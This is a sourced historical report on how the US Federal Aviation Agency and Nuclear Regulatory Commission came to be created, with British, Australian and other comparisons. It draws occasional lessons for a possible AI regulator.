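In 1948 a technical commission recommended new equipment for the airways, and the Truman administration adopted the plan a year later, but the money went to the Korean War instead. Under Eisenhower, the Commerce Department repeatedly cut the budget of the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA) (Milner and Garonzik 1983, *FAA's Silver Anniversary*). In 1955 the CAA had as many staff as in 1947, although airline passenger traffic had doubled since 1949.

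Controllers estimated a plane's position from the altitude, speed and heading its pilot radioed in, and they could be wrong by more than five miles, so they kept planes at the same altitude at least ten minutes apart. A plane flying at 300 miles an hour covers 50 miles in that time. The jets that airlines were about to buy would cover 100 miles at 600 miles an hour, which would halve the number of planes that could fit on a route at one altitude.

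The CAA couldn't solve this alone. It needed the CAB to change a safety rule, and its airspace disputes with the Air Force or the Navy went to the Air Coordinating Committee, which represented several departments. Elwood "Pete" Quesada, a retired Air Force general who later chaired the committee, called it "the most unsuccessful, abortive conglomerate of conflicting interest", according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*, a history based largely on the president's papers.

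The first push for reform came from insiders. In January 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, who chaired Eisenhower's committee on government organisation, complained to his brother Laurence, the major stockholder in Eastern Airlines, that nobody had taken a good look at the country's future air transport problems. The committee hired William Harding, an investment banker, whose report that December recommended a much larger study. Eisenhower gave that study to Edward Curtis, a retired general, in February 1956. Accidents may have mattered even at this stage. An airliner and a company plane collided over Cincinnati in January 1955, killing 15 people, and Milner and Garonzik think this showed the White House that earlier reassurances had been wrong.

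According to TIME's *The Shrinking Air*, pilots estimated that commercial flights had four near misses a day. The airlines, with tacit support from the Air Force, also attacked Frederick Lee, the head of the CAA, over the agency's obsolete traffic control, and he resigned in December 1955.

### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956 two airliners left Los Angeles three minutes apart. Controllers had assigned a Trans World Airlines (TWA) plane to 19,000 feet and a United Air Lines plane to 21,000. The TWA captain asked to climb to 21,000 feet to avoid bad weather, and the controllers refused because the United plane was there. He then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, and they cleared him to do so. That clearance made him responsible for seeing and avoiding other planes, and he climbed to 21,000 feet under it. Nobody told the United pilot about the TWA plane, and no rule required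 anyone to. The planes collided over the Grand Canyon in daylight, in an uncrowded sky, and all 128 people aboard died.

The CAB found that the pilots had not seen each other in time, and also blamed a shortage of traffic control facilities and staff. Congress first responded by increasing the CAA's funding. Funds for airway facilities rose from $16 million in the fiscal year that ended on the day of the crash to $75 million in the next, according to the FAA's historical chronology (2022). Two years later the CAA's whole budget had doubled to $565 million.

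Some of the apparent reaction to the crash began before it. The FAA's chronology dates the start of hearings by Robert Mollohan's House subcommittee to 25 June, five days before the crash, and attributes them to Harding's report. The hearings already covered how the government should organise its work on aviation. TIME's *Aviation*, however, reported in July that the collision had "stirred to action" the subcommittee.

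### A plan with a deadline

Curtis was still working on his report when the planes collided. In April 1957 he sent Eisenhower an interim proposal for a temporary Airways Modernization Board, which would develop traffic control equipment for civil and military use. Congress passed it almost word for word, and Eisenhower signed it on 14 August. Curtis's final report, in May 1957, forecast that take-offs and landings would rise from 65 million in 1956 to 115 million in 1975. It recommended an independent Federal Aviation Agency to manage the needs that civil and military aviation had in common.

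In the law that created the temporary board, Congress set the board to expire in June 1960 and asked for a plan for an independent aviation authority by 15 January 1959. In November 1957 the directors of the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, passed a resolution in favour of an independent agency that would make safety rules and run a common system for civil and military flights. By the end of that year the president's adviser had also designed the agency.

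Meanwhile, the gap in the rules that had led to the Grand Canyon collision remained. In December 1957 the CAA designated all airspace above 24,000 feet over the continental United States as a control area, but in good weather military and private pilots could still fly through it without telling a controller, because only the CAB could change the rule that allowed this.

### From collision to signature in 1958

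On 21 April 1958 an Air Force fighter hit a United airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. On 20 May a military training jet hit a Capital Airlines plane over Brunswick, Maryland, killing 12. On 21 May Mike Monroney, an Oklahoma Democrat who chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee, introduced a bill for a Federal Aviation Agency. By 22 May he had 33 cosponsors, and Oren Harris of Arkansas had introduced the same bill in the House. Drafting probably began before the Brunswick collision, since a bill of that scope takes longer than a day to write and Monroney had Curtis's report to work from.

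The administration had no position when the Senate hearings opened on 22 May, and it asked for a two-week delay. On 3 June Eisenhower and Quesada, by now his aviation adviser, met the Commerce Secretary and the deputy Defense Secretary to make sure that both departments would give up the powers the new agency needed. Three days later Quesada told the Cabinet that the bill would be acceptable with about six changes, mainly to make the agency answer to the president rather than to Congress and to give the military a role in it. The Cabinet agreed.

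In his *Special Message to the Congress*, Eisenhower (1958) asked legislators on 13 June to act during the current session. He said he had planned to send a proposal early in the next session, but the Maryland collision had made the need urgent. The Senate passed the bill on 14 July and the House on 4 August, both by voice vote, so there is no record of who voted against it. Eisenhower signed it on 23 August, 94 days after Monroney introduced it.

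The existing bodies acted before the new agency was created. Three days after the Maryland collision, the armed forces announced that they would voluntarily curtail some kinds of flying. On 28 May the CAB let the CAA ban visual flight, in any weather, on designated routes between 17,000 and 35,000 feet, and the CAA named five such routes in June. These measures can support either side of the argument about whether a new agency was necessary. The existing bodies could act within days, but they did so only after two more collisions, nearly two years after the one over the Grand Canyon.

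### What moved, and from whom

| Power | Who held it before | Who held it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control, licences for pilots, certificates for aircraft | CAA, in the Commerce Department | Federal Aviation Agency |
| Safety rules | CAB | Federal Aviation Agency |
| Development of new control systems | Airways Modernization Board | Federal Aviation Agency |
| Disputes over civil and military airspace | Air Coordinating Committee | Federal Aviation Agency |
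| Cause of accidents | CAB | CAB, with the agency taking part |
| Routes and fares | CAB | CAB |

The new agency had a statutory basis, its own staff and budget, access to the firms it inspected, and the power to ground a pilot or an aircraft, so it passes the four tests for a dedicated regulator. Congress kept the dual mandate that dated from 1926. According to Milner and Garonzik, nobody else in the executive branch could overrule the agency's administrator on safety. However, a pilot or firm that lost a certificate could appeal to the CAB, which could reverse the decision.

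Curtis had wanted the agency to investigate accidents too. Eisenhower proposed in his message that the agency gather the facts but that the CAB decide the cause, so that the decision would be independent of those responsible for traffic control. The Bureau of Air Commerce had lacked that independence in 1935, when it reported on a crash in which its own equipment was under suspicion.

Almost none of these powers were new. Congress mostly transferred them from bodies that already used them on an industry accustomed to licences, which is easier than imposing licences on an industry that has never had them. The United States has no licensing regime for firms that train AI models, so a new AI regulator would have none to take over. The Federal Aviation Agency was separate for less than nine years. In 1967 it became part of the new Department of Transportation and was renamed the Federal Aviation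 Administration.

### Why the military question was hard

A controller can keep two planes apart only if both pilots must follow the controller's instructions. Both collisions of 1958 involved a military jet, so an agency with authority over only civil flights would not have removed the cause. But a pilot sent to intercept an attacker cannot wait for a civilian official's permission, and the Defense Department had its own airfields, radars and controllers.

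The CAA and the military had argued for years even over shared equipment. The CAA was committed to one system for telling pilots their distance from a ground station, while the Navy had developed another, TACAN, which the Air Force also adopted. The interdepartmental board that was supposed to settle the matter deadlocked. The two sides reached a compromise in August 1956, some weeks after the Grand Canyon collision.

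Eisenhower asked that the agency have "full and paramount authority" over airspace, except in a "military emergency or urgent military necessity". The exception was broad, so its effect depended heavily on who decided what was urgent. Eisenhower also wanted military officers on the agency's staff, including in positions of authority, and the first administrator signed an agreement with the services on the terms of their assignment. Anyone who planned an airport or a missile site would have to notify the administrator first, so that he could advise on its effect on air traffic.

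The head of the agency had to be a civilian, so Quesada resigned his commission as a retired officer to take the job. Congress later restored his commission. Curtis and Quesada's backgrounds probably made the bargain easier. Both were retired generals who had served under Eisenhower in the war, so the Pentagon could hardly complain that the plan came from civilians who didn't understand its needs.

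### What the public is known to have wanted

No known poll from 1956 to 1958 asked about an aviation agency, though one may exist. The Eno Center for Transportation's history cites many letters between officials but none from the public to Congress. Any claim that a majority wanted the agency therefore rests on press coverage and later accounts.

The press did blame the government. After the Grand Canyon collision, the trade magazine *Aviation Week* (1956) ran an editorial headed "We Are All to Blame", which attacked a "bureaucratic charade" by officials. Between the two collisions of 1958, *The Crowded Sky*, in the student paper The Harvard Crimson, called for better traffic control. It argued that a pilot needs at least three seconds to see and react to an approaching plane. In that time, two planes flying head-on at 300 miles an hour each get half a mile closer to each other. By June,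 *Aviation Week* (1958) was calling the proposed agency "long-awaited", but its readers worked in aviation.

Milner and Garonzik write that people across the country were horrified by the Grand Canyon crash for months, and that the public learned for the first time how primitive traffic control was. They were writing for the FAA's staff magazine on its 25th anniversary, which may have encouraged them to exaggerate the public's reaction. Still, the jump in the CAA's budget suggests that Congress at least acted as if voters cared.

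In 1987 Gallup found that 55% of Americans thought the government was doing too little about air safety, while 31% were satisfied, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported. Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same answer. The country had had a dedicated aviation regulator since 1958, so a general question about air safety before then would have shown little about whether people wanted a new agency. Americans who now tell pollsters that the government does too little about AI may want a regulator, but people who already have one can give the same answer.

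### Accidents, jets, airlines and the plan

Accidents explain the timing best. The FAA's chronology lists 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955, but they changed little because most involved small planes and few deaths. A single collision that killed 128 people was a focusing event. The best evidence about 1958 is Eisenhower's message, in which he gave the Maryland collision as his reason for not waiting until the next session. On that evidence, the collisions of 1958 brought the proposal forward by roughly seven or eight months.

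It is harder to say whether Congress would have passed a bill in 1959 without the 1958 collisions. *Air Law*, a comment on the new act in the *Michigan Law Review*, said that it took "several major air tragedies" to awaken Congress to the need for immediate action. However, Congress had asked for a plan in 1957, before either of those collisions. That request came after the Grand Canyon collision, so the legislative record doesn't show what Congress would have done without any disaster.

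Eisenhower's other aviation proposals offer a rough comparison. In three budgets, from January 1958 to January 1961, he asked Congress to charge airway users more through fuel taxes, but Congress did not act until 1970. He also wanted to wind down federal grants for airports, but after months of deadlock in 1959 Congress extended them at the existing rate. The president's support was not enough to pass either measure, even though Curtis's expert report had backed the fuel taxes. These measures would have cost airspace users or local governments money, whereas the agency cost no one outside the government much, and the departments that lost powers answered to the president.

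The expected arrival of jet airliners explains why the studies were done. Rockefeller's complaint, Harding's report and Curtis's forecasts all concerned future traffic, and Pan American began flying its first Boeing 707s to Paris on 26 October 1958, two months after the signing. The FAA's official histories name both the approaching jets and the collisions as causes. The jets gave the government a rough deadline for a better system, but they don't explain why Congress acted that summer.

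The airlines supported the new agency, whereas most proposed regulators face opposition from the industry they would regulate. Their motives were partly commercial, because congestion delayed flights and limited how many planes they could use. Their resolution came six months after Curtis's report, so they endorsed the design rather than originating it, although they had helped to discredit the CAA in 1955.

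Without the plan, the 1958 collisions might have led only to more money and emergency rules, as the 1956 collision mostly did in its first year. The order of events suggests that experts and officials designed the agency, the airlines agreed to it, and Congress passed it sooner because of the collisions. The public probably made delay look dangerous to politicians. There is no sign that voters chose this kind of agency over a stronger Civil Aeronautics Administration.

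### Britain and Australia

Britain's aviation regulator grew out of an inquiry into the airline industry. In 1967 the government appointed a committee under Sir Ronald Edwards to examine the economics of British airlines and how the state licensed them. At the time, one board licensed air services, another dealt with the airworthiness of aircraft, and a government department had other safety duties. The Edwards report of 1969 recommended that a single Civil Aviation Authority take over both economic and safety regulation.

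A Labour government had appointed the committee. Changes of governing party have ended many plans for regulators, but the Conservative government that followed put the committee's main recommendation into law in the Civil Aviation Act of 1971. The authority began work in April 1972 and also took charge of civil air traffic control. Britain had suffered serious air crashes in the 1960s, but the committee's task was to sort out the industry's structure, so the case is closer to the expert route than to the American mixture.

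Australia's Civil Aviation Authority, founded in 1988, was already in place when two small airlines had fatal accidents. In June 1993 a Monarch Airlines plane crashed near Young, New South Wales, killing all seven people aboard. In October 1994 a Seaview Air plane disappeared on its way to Lord Howe Island with nine aboard. Critics asked how the authority had allowed such operators to keep flying.

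The authority regulated airlines' safety and ran air traffic control, for which it charged them. In 1995 Parliament split it into the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, which took over safety regulation, and Airservices Australia, which took over air traffic control. Congress had put both jobs in one agency in 1958 because it thought the agency directing traffic should also write the rules.

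## From the Atomic Energy Commission to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1946 to 1975

The US Congress founded the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, after a public argument about who should control the bomb. It did not create a dedicated nuclear regulator until 1974, when it abolished the AEC and divided the work between a research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose main job is safety regulation. No accident that frightened the whole country had forced the change. When one did happen, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Congress did not create another agency.

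### Soldiers or civilians

The first bill came from the War Department, which wanted to keep atomic energy secret and under military control long after the war, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. In October 1945, President Truman urged Congress to support it. The bill, called May-Johnson after its two sponsors, would have put a commission of officers and civilians in charge of all forms of atomic energy. People who broke its secrecy rules could have gone to prison for ten years. According to Garisto's *December 1945*, many physicists thought the bill threatened their entire discipline.

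The scientists who had built the bomb disagreed about the bill. Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found it acceptable, as did Robert Oppenheimer, with some misgivings. But many of their colleagues in the wartime laboratories at Chicago and Oak Ridge had tolerated military control only because of the war, and now wanted to exchange results freely again. They organised and lobbied in Washington, which slowed the bill, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Truman then quietly withdrew his support.

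Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, got the Senate to set up a special committee on atomic energy with himself as chairman. After weeks of daily hearings, he introduced his own bill on 20 December 1945. It proposed full-time commissioners and civilian custody of atomic weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, objected to both. Truman backed the bill in a letter dated 1 February 1946 and wrote that the hearings had given the public "a clearer insight" into the problem (Truman Library (1946)).

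In March the committee voted to give a military board a say over the new commission's work. Thousands of people wrote to the committee to protest, and it narrowed the board's role. TIME reported that the House later tried to put one military member on the commission but backed down after the Senate refused. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

Letters show how strongly people feel, but only the people who write them. Pollsters reached a wider public, but they asked mainly whether the United States should keep the secret of the bomb, and most people said it should. TIME's *The Congress* reported that the senators agreed, although scientists insisted that there was no secret to guard. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that late changes to McMahon's bill added heavy punishments for passing on nuclear secrets. The organised minority therefore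 got the civilian control it wanted, but the law also included the secrecy that most people in the polls supported and that the senators wanted anyway.

The AEC was not a regulator at first, because the 1946 act gave the government a virtual monopoly on atomic technology and there were no private nuclear firms to regulate.

### The dual mandate of 1954

By 1954 the Cold War had reversed the government's policy. Officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would be first to develop civilian nuclear power, and one AEC commissioner warned of a "nuclear power race". Utilities and manufacturers complained to the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, that secrecy was holding them back. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors. It also left the AEC with three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting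 the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock 2010), the NRC's own history, calls these jobs incompatible within a single agency.

The AEC had real power over reactor owners, because it could refuse them a permit to build a plant or a licence to run it. But it was not a dedicated regulator, because regulation was the smallest of its jobs. Even in 1969, only $9 million (3.8%) of the $239 million it received for developing and regulating civilian reactors went to regulation. By 1974 the share had reached 14%.

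The AEC's leaders worried about regulating too much. In 1955 one commissioner said the danger was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The leaders did not ignore safety, because they knew that a bad accident could destroy the industry. But when a company was ready to build a reactor and nobody could yet answer a safety question about it, they tended to let construction go ahead.

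The first such choice came in 1956. A group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused the governor of Michigan's request for the experts' report. In August the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, with the word "conditional" added. The plant eventually ran, and after it reached full power, 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies melted. No radiation escaped, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders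 and colleagues, 2026).

The permit infuriated members of the Joint Committee, who had not received the experts' report either. Its chairman, Clinton Anderson, told his staff to study whether to split the promotion and regulation of nuclear power between separate agencies. The staff advised against it for the time being, mainly because an agency that only regulated would have trouble recruiting qualified people. Sceptics of an AI agency make a similar argument today.

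Anderson settled for smaller reforms. He wanted the expert committee written into law, its reports published, and a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three ideas, but he attached them to a bill it badly wanted, under which the government would insure reactor owners for up to $500 million beyond what private insurers offered. Congress passed the package in 1957. A separate regulator had therefore been an option for 17 years when Congress took it up.

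### How the AEC lost trust

In the 1950s the few polls on nuclear power found the public strongly in favour. Opinion began to change because of nuclear weapons tests rather than reactors. Tests in the atmosphere scattered radioactive fallout far from the test sites, scientists disagreed in public about how dangerous it was, and people became warier of radiation from any source. Proposed reactors soon met local opposition. In 1963 and 1964 protests helped to stop one plant in the middle of New York City and another at Bodega Bay in California, close to the San Andreas fault. Opponents could stop a particular plant without a new agency or a new law.

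Utilities then began ordering reactors much faster. They ordered 4 in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them for 800 megawatts or more, when nobody had run a reactor much above 200 megawatts. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. Walker and Wellock report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and Longstreth and colleagues put it at 37 months in 1970. One utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. The delays frustrated the industry while the AEC was also losing the public's trust.

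Environmentalists had mixed feelings about nuclear power at first, since it did not pollute the air. Many turned against it because reactors discharged warm cooling water into rivers and lakes, where it could harm fish. The AEC said that it had no legal authority over any hazard except radiation. The courts agreed, but critics took the agency's position as proof that it was protecting the industry's profits.

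Critics also attacked the AEC's limits on radiation exposure. The agency allowed a plant to expose a member of the public to up to 0.5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year, and limited the average for a large population to 0.17 rem. In late 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, claimed that if everyone in the country received 0.17 rem a year, 17,000 more people would get cancer each year. They later raised the figure to 32,000.

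The AEC replied that the cancer estimates were extrapolated from the effects of much higher doses, and that the whole country could not possibly receive the dose allowed at a plant's boundary. The second reply was strong. In 1968 most plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity they were allowed to put into water and less than 1% of what they were allowed to put into air. The first estimate, 17,000 extra cancers a year, assumed that about 200 million Americans would each receive 0.17 rem. That comes to 34 million rem, or one extra cancer for every 2,000 rem. At the same ratio, if the whole population had received even 1% of the permitted dose, there would have been about 170 extra cancers a year.

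Most radiation experts sided with the AEC, but in June 1971 it still proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100. The industry protested, and many critics doubted that the AEC would enforce the new limits.

The dispute over emergency cooling did more damage, because this time the AEC had something to hide. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must flood the core before it melts. The AEC had relied on the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to hold in any radioactivity if that system failed. In 1967 a task force reported that a melted core might break through the shell. That made the emergency system the main protection, and the AEC had very little experimental evidence that it worked.

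Late in 1970 and early in 1971, researchers at an AEC site in Idaho ran tests with an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break as the original water and never reached the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to show that existing plants were unsafe. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the Joint Committee, while it rushed to issue interim rules. When the news got out, critics called for the 11 plants then running to shut down.

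The AEC held public hearings on the rules to try to settle the matter. The hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973, took up 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to an Energy Department history reproduced by the advocacy group ICAAD. They exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts and led to a final rule that differed from the interim one in only a few important ways. The AEC might have kept its reputation intact if it had admitted its uncertainty in 1971.

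The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC chose to rely on other agencies' assessments and to consider environmental issues in licensing hearings only if someone raised them. Environmentalists sued over a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, and on 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". The decision added about two years to the licensing cases then before the AEC.

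James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, decided not to appeal. In October he told industry groups not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles", and said it should act mainly as a referee. But the AEC was still promoting the industry, and critics kept pointing this out, with one comparing the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse.

### Why the split came in 1974

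In his first plan for energy, in 1971, President Nixon proposed a large Department of Natural Resources that would set policy and funding for the AEC's research but leave the AEC to run its programmes. Congress didn't pass the plan. On 29 June 1973 he proposed breaking up the AEC instead. Its laboratories and weapons work would go to a new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), along with research from other departments, and its licensing staff would become a separate Nuclear Energy Commission.

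The plan came more than three months before the Arab oil embargo, so the embargo can't have inspired it, though it did speed it up. The plan was tied to a proposal for a new department that many in Congress opposed, and on 7 November 1973 Nixon went on television to ask Congress to deal with the research agency separately and at once. He argued that the country needed to become self-sufficient in energy. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), treats the separation of regulation from promotion as an additional purpose and a response to growing criticism.

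Nixon seems to have wanted the new regulator mainly to speed up licensing. Walker and Wellock describe it as an agency that could concentrate on licensing and "presumably speed up" the process. The Joint Committee had been impatient for more reactors since the 1950s, and in 1971 it had pressed the AEC to eliminate delays. One of its senior members, Chet Holifield, sponsored the House bill. Critics of the AEC expected the new agency to be stricter with the industry because it would no longer have to promote it. Both groups could support the split because the bill did not settle whether the new agency would be faster or stricter.

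The bill as introduced did little for the critics, since it would have renamed the AEC and kept its regulatory staff as they were. In hearings from December 1973 to March 1974, environmental groups and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had led the attack on the cooling rules, told the Senate committee that they feared a weak regulator and a research agency biased towards nuclear power. The committee rewrote the bill in response to suggestions from both sides.

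| | As the administration proposed it | As the Senate committee rewrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Sitting AEC commissioners keep their seats without a new vote | The Senate must confirm every member; new members must meet rules on party balance and expertise |
| Organisation | One director supervises all regulatory staff | Three directors, for reactor safety, nuclear materials and safety research, report directly to the commission |
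| Safety research | ERDA and contractors do it for the regulator | The regulator has its own research staff |
| Citizen groups in licensing cases | No provision | The regulator must share technical reports and consider requests for new studies |
| Defects in plants | No provision | Penalties for company staff who fail to report them |

The committee approved its version by ten votes to none. Organised critics thus visibly influenced the regulator's design, though an administration with other aims had proposed it. After a conference between the two houses, Congress settled on the name Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Nixon had resigned by then, so Gerald Ford signed the act on 11 October 1974. The NRC opened on 19 January 1975.

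The NRC passes the four tests for a dedicated regulator. As with the aviation agency of 1958, Congress mostly transferred existing powers. The budget office expected the NRC to have 1,923 staff, compared with 1,400 in the AEC's regulatory division. It expected an operating budget of $125 million, more than twice the division's. Much of the increase was for safety research. The Energy Research and Development Administration was to take over the AEC's laboratories, where some 85,000 contractors worked, and 5,988 of its permanent staff.

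Activists asked for these changes, and by 1971 distrust of the AEC was growing. Walker and Wellock cite polls from other years, but none from 1973 or 1974 on whether to separate the AEC's two jobs. They report that a survey taken after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident was the first to find more people against building new nuclear plants than in favour, so supporters probably still outnumbered opponents in 1974. There is no evidence that many Americans had a view on which agency should license nuclear power.

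### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The emergency cooling system came on as designed, but the operators, confused by their instruments, cut its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. For several days officials feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode. About 144,000 people left the area over five days, and President Carter toured the plant. Very little radiation escaped, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

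Few issues are ever as salient as nuclear safety was that spring. The accident also changed opinion of the technology itself, which focusing events don't always do. Support for nuclear power fell sharply, though most people did not want to close the existing plants.

Carter appointed a commission of experts, some for nuclear power and some against it, under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission's report in October 1979 criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety and found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top". Congress had separated promotion from regulation by law, but many of the same people were still doing the regulating. The commission proposed replacing the NRC's five-member board with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. Carter kept the board but gave its chairman more power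 through a reorganisation plan in 1980.

The NRC made the larger changes itself. It stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, tightened the training and testing of operators, and set up an office to study data from working reactors. Malfunctions like the one at Three Mile Island had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. Congress pushed the NRC to improve emergency planning, and the agency began to require a plan for evacuating people within ten miles of each plant. The NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

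No new agency followed, most likely because one already existed and had enough legal power to do these things. Aviation reformers in the 1950s could argue that nobody was in charge of the airways, but in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was clearly in charge of reactors. Critics complained that it had done the job badly, which was a reason for new rules and new managers rather than a new agency. The airlines had also supported the aviation agency, whereas the utilities had little to gain from a stronger nuclear regulator.

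After the Three Mile Island accident, intense public attention and an expert plan were not enough to make the president or Congress replace a regulator that could reform itself. The case therefore can't show what a similar accident would have done in an industry with no regulator. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union had even less effect on American institutions. A poll that May found 78% of Americans opposed to building more nuclear plants, but the NRC stayed as it was.

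Opposition worked better against individual plants, and a governor who wanted to stop one did not need a new agency. After 1979 the NRC could not license a plant without a workable emergency plan, and it had no power to make states cooperate. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and Massachusetts did the same for Seabrook, just over the border in New Hampshire.

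### How secure the NRC has been

According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle 2025), a history of the 1974 act, the NRC survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. By then, its critics were no longer mainly people who thought it too soft. Utilities complained that its inspectors demanded more than the rules required, and in a utility-funded 1994 survey, 41% of plant employees reported retribution for refusing an NRC request. Congress took up the industry's complaints in the mid-1990s, when Three Mile Island was a distant memory for most voters, and pressed for more flexible oversight, which the NRC introduced from 2000.

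In 2024 Congress required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to reflect the benefits of nuclear energy. This reversed some of the thinking behind the 1974 act, but it didn't restore the dual mandate, since the NRC still has no duty to build or fund reactors.

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to review all its rules and guidance and set deadlines for its decisions on reactors, including 18 months for a new reactor. More than 25 sets of new rules were under way by July 2026. Trump dismissed one of the commissioners in June 2025. When government funding lapsed that October, the NRC stopped normal operations, but a notice on its website said that work under the executive order would continue, along with critical safety functions.

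The statute has kept the NRC in existence, but a president can still limit its independence by changing its priorities, timetable and membership without a new law. A president who disagreed with the purpose of an AI regulator could put the same pressure on it, even if it had a statutory basis.

Longstreth and colleagues want more reactors and support many of the reforms, which makes their caution more persuasive. They warn that too much restructuring could slow the NRC down, and that nuclear power could lose the public support it has regained if people come to doubt the agency's independence. The AEC's attempts to protect the industry from delay gave its opponents their best argument.

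## Nuclear regulators in Britain, Japan, Germany and India

Britain had no nuclear regulator when a reactor caught fire at Windscale in 1957, unlike the United States at the time of Three Mile Island. Japan had one at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, but it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Both countries passed nuclear safety laws within two years of their accidents. West Germany and India responded to accidents abroad. West Germany had a new ministry six weeks after Chernobyl, while India took more than 14 years after Fukushima to give its regulator a statutory basis.

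### Britain

In the spring of 1956, about 18 months before the Windscale fire, the Labour MP William Warbey asked whether it was time to license private reactors. R. A. Butler replied for the government that there were no statutory limits, and that any control it needed came from the fuel monopoly of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, the public corporation that developed nuclear technology. The exchange is in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, under *State and private industry relationship*.

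The Authority also ran Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, where two reactors made plutonium for bombs. In October 1957, staff heated one reactor's core to release energy that had built up in the graphite. A second heating went faster than expected, a fuel canister burst, and the uranium caught fire in the air that cooled the reactor. Filters in the chimneys caught much of the radioactivity, but enough escaped for officials to ban milk from nearby farms. *The Times* called the fire a "mishap". *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation* (Batten, 2011) finds that farmers and the public were concerned despite the calm press coverage, but no known poll from 1957 to 1959 measured that concern.

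Sir William Penney, who had led the development of the British bomb, investigated the fire within weeks. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published only a summary, and the full report stayed secret until 1988. A second inquiry, under the industrialist Sir Alexander Fleck, examined the Authority's organisation. Its report on health and safety, published in January 1958, named eight departments and offices with some responsibility for atomic safety.

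On 27 January another Labour MP, Arthur Palmer, asked whether the government would consider an independent inspectorate for all nuclear establishments. The minister, Reginald Maudling, replied that the Authority should first study the report, according to Hansard (1958). Two weeks later the government announced a system of licences and inspection in a written answer to one of its own backbenchers, so other MPs could not question it on the spot. The system would cover every reactor on land except those of the Authority and, as it turned out, of government departments, so Windscale would have been exempt.

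It is unclear how much of this was due to the fire. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* credits the fire with the act and the inspectorate, but the same magazine's *UKAEA's first 50 years* says the fire hastened the creation of an independent inspectorate that had already been proposed. Work on the insurance half of the law had certainly begun before the fire. Officials were writing to each other about how to insure reactors in November 1956, and by April 1957 the insurers had reported that they could provide cover. The electricity boards were building nuclear power stations, and people living nearby needed to know who would pay for an accident. But Butler had seen no need for licensing in 1956, so the fire probably did more for the safety half of the law than for the insurance half.

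Under the bill, the Minister of Power would license each site and could attach safety conditions, change them or revoke the licence. The owner would have to pay for radiation damage, up to £5 million per accident, even if no one had been negligent. Lord Mills, the minister, told the House of Lords in November 1958 that claims after Windscale had come to less than £100,000, according to Hansard.

Mills defended the Authority's exemption by arguing that its work was experimental, so inspectors would have to be as expert as its own scientists. Maudling told the Commons that the Authority's people knew most about the subject and that licensing them seemed "rather pointless". The prime minister would direct the Authority to follow the new safety codes as far as practicable. Mills and Maudling were arguing for self-regulation 16 months after a fire in the Authority's own reactor.

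Labour did not vote against the bill, and Alfred Robens, speaking for the party, said that it accepted the bill because it provided a code of safety and inspection (Hansard, 1959). Some in the party had objections. Lord Wilmot, a former Labour minister, asked why the government was legislating when it knew of only one private reactor, and Roy Mason, a Labour MP, wanted the state to build all reactors. Members spent far more time on compensation than on the inspectorate, and the most visible change to the bill was to the time limit for claims. The first version gave victims ten years. Wilmot pointed out that the harm might take twenty years to appear, and by the time the bill reached the Commons the limit was thirty. Speakers from both sides supported the bill at the final Commons debate in July 1959. The new law played no visible part in the general election that October.

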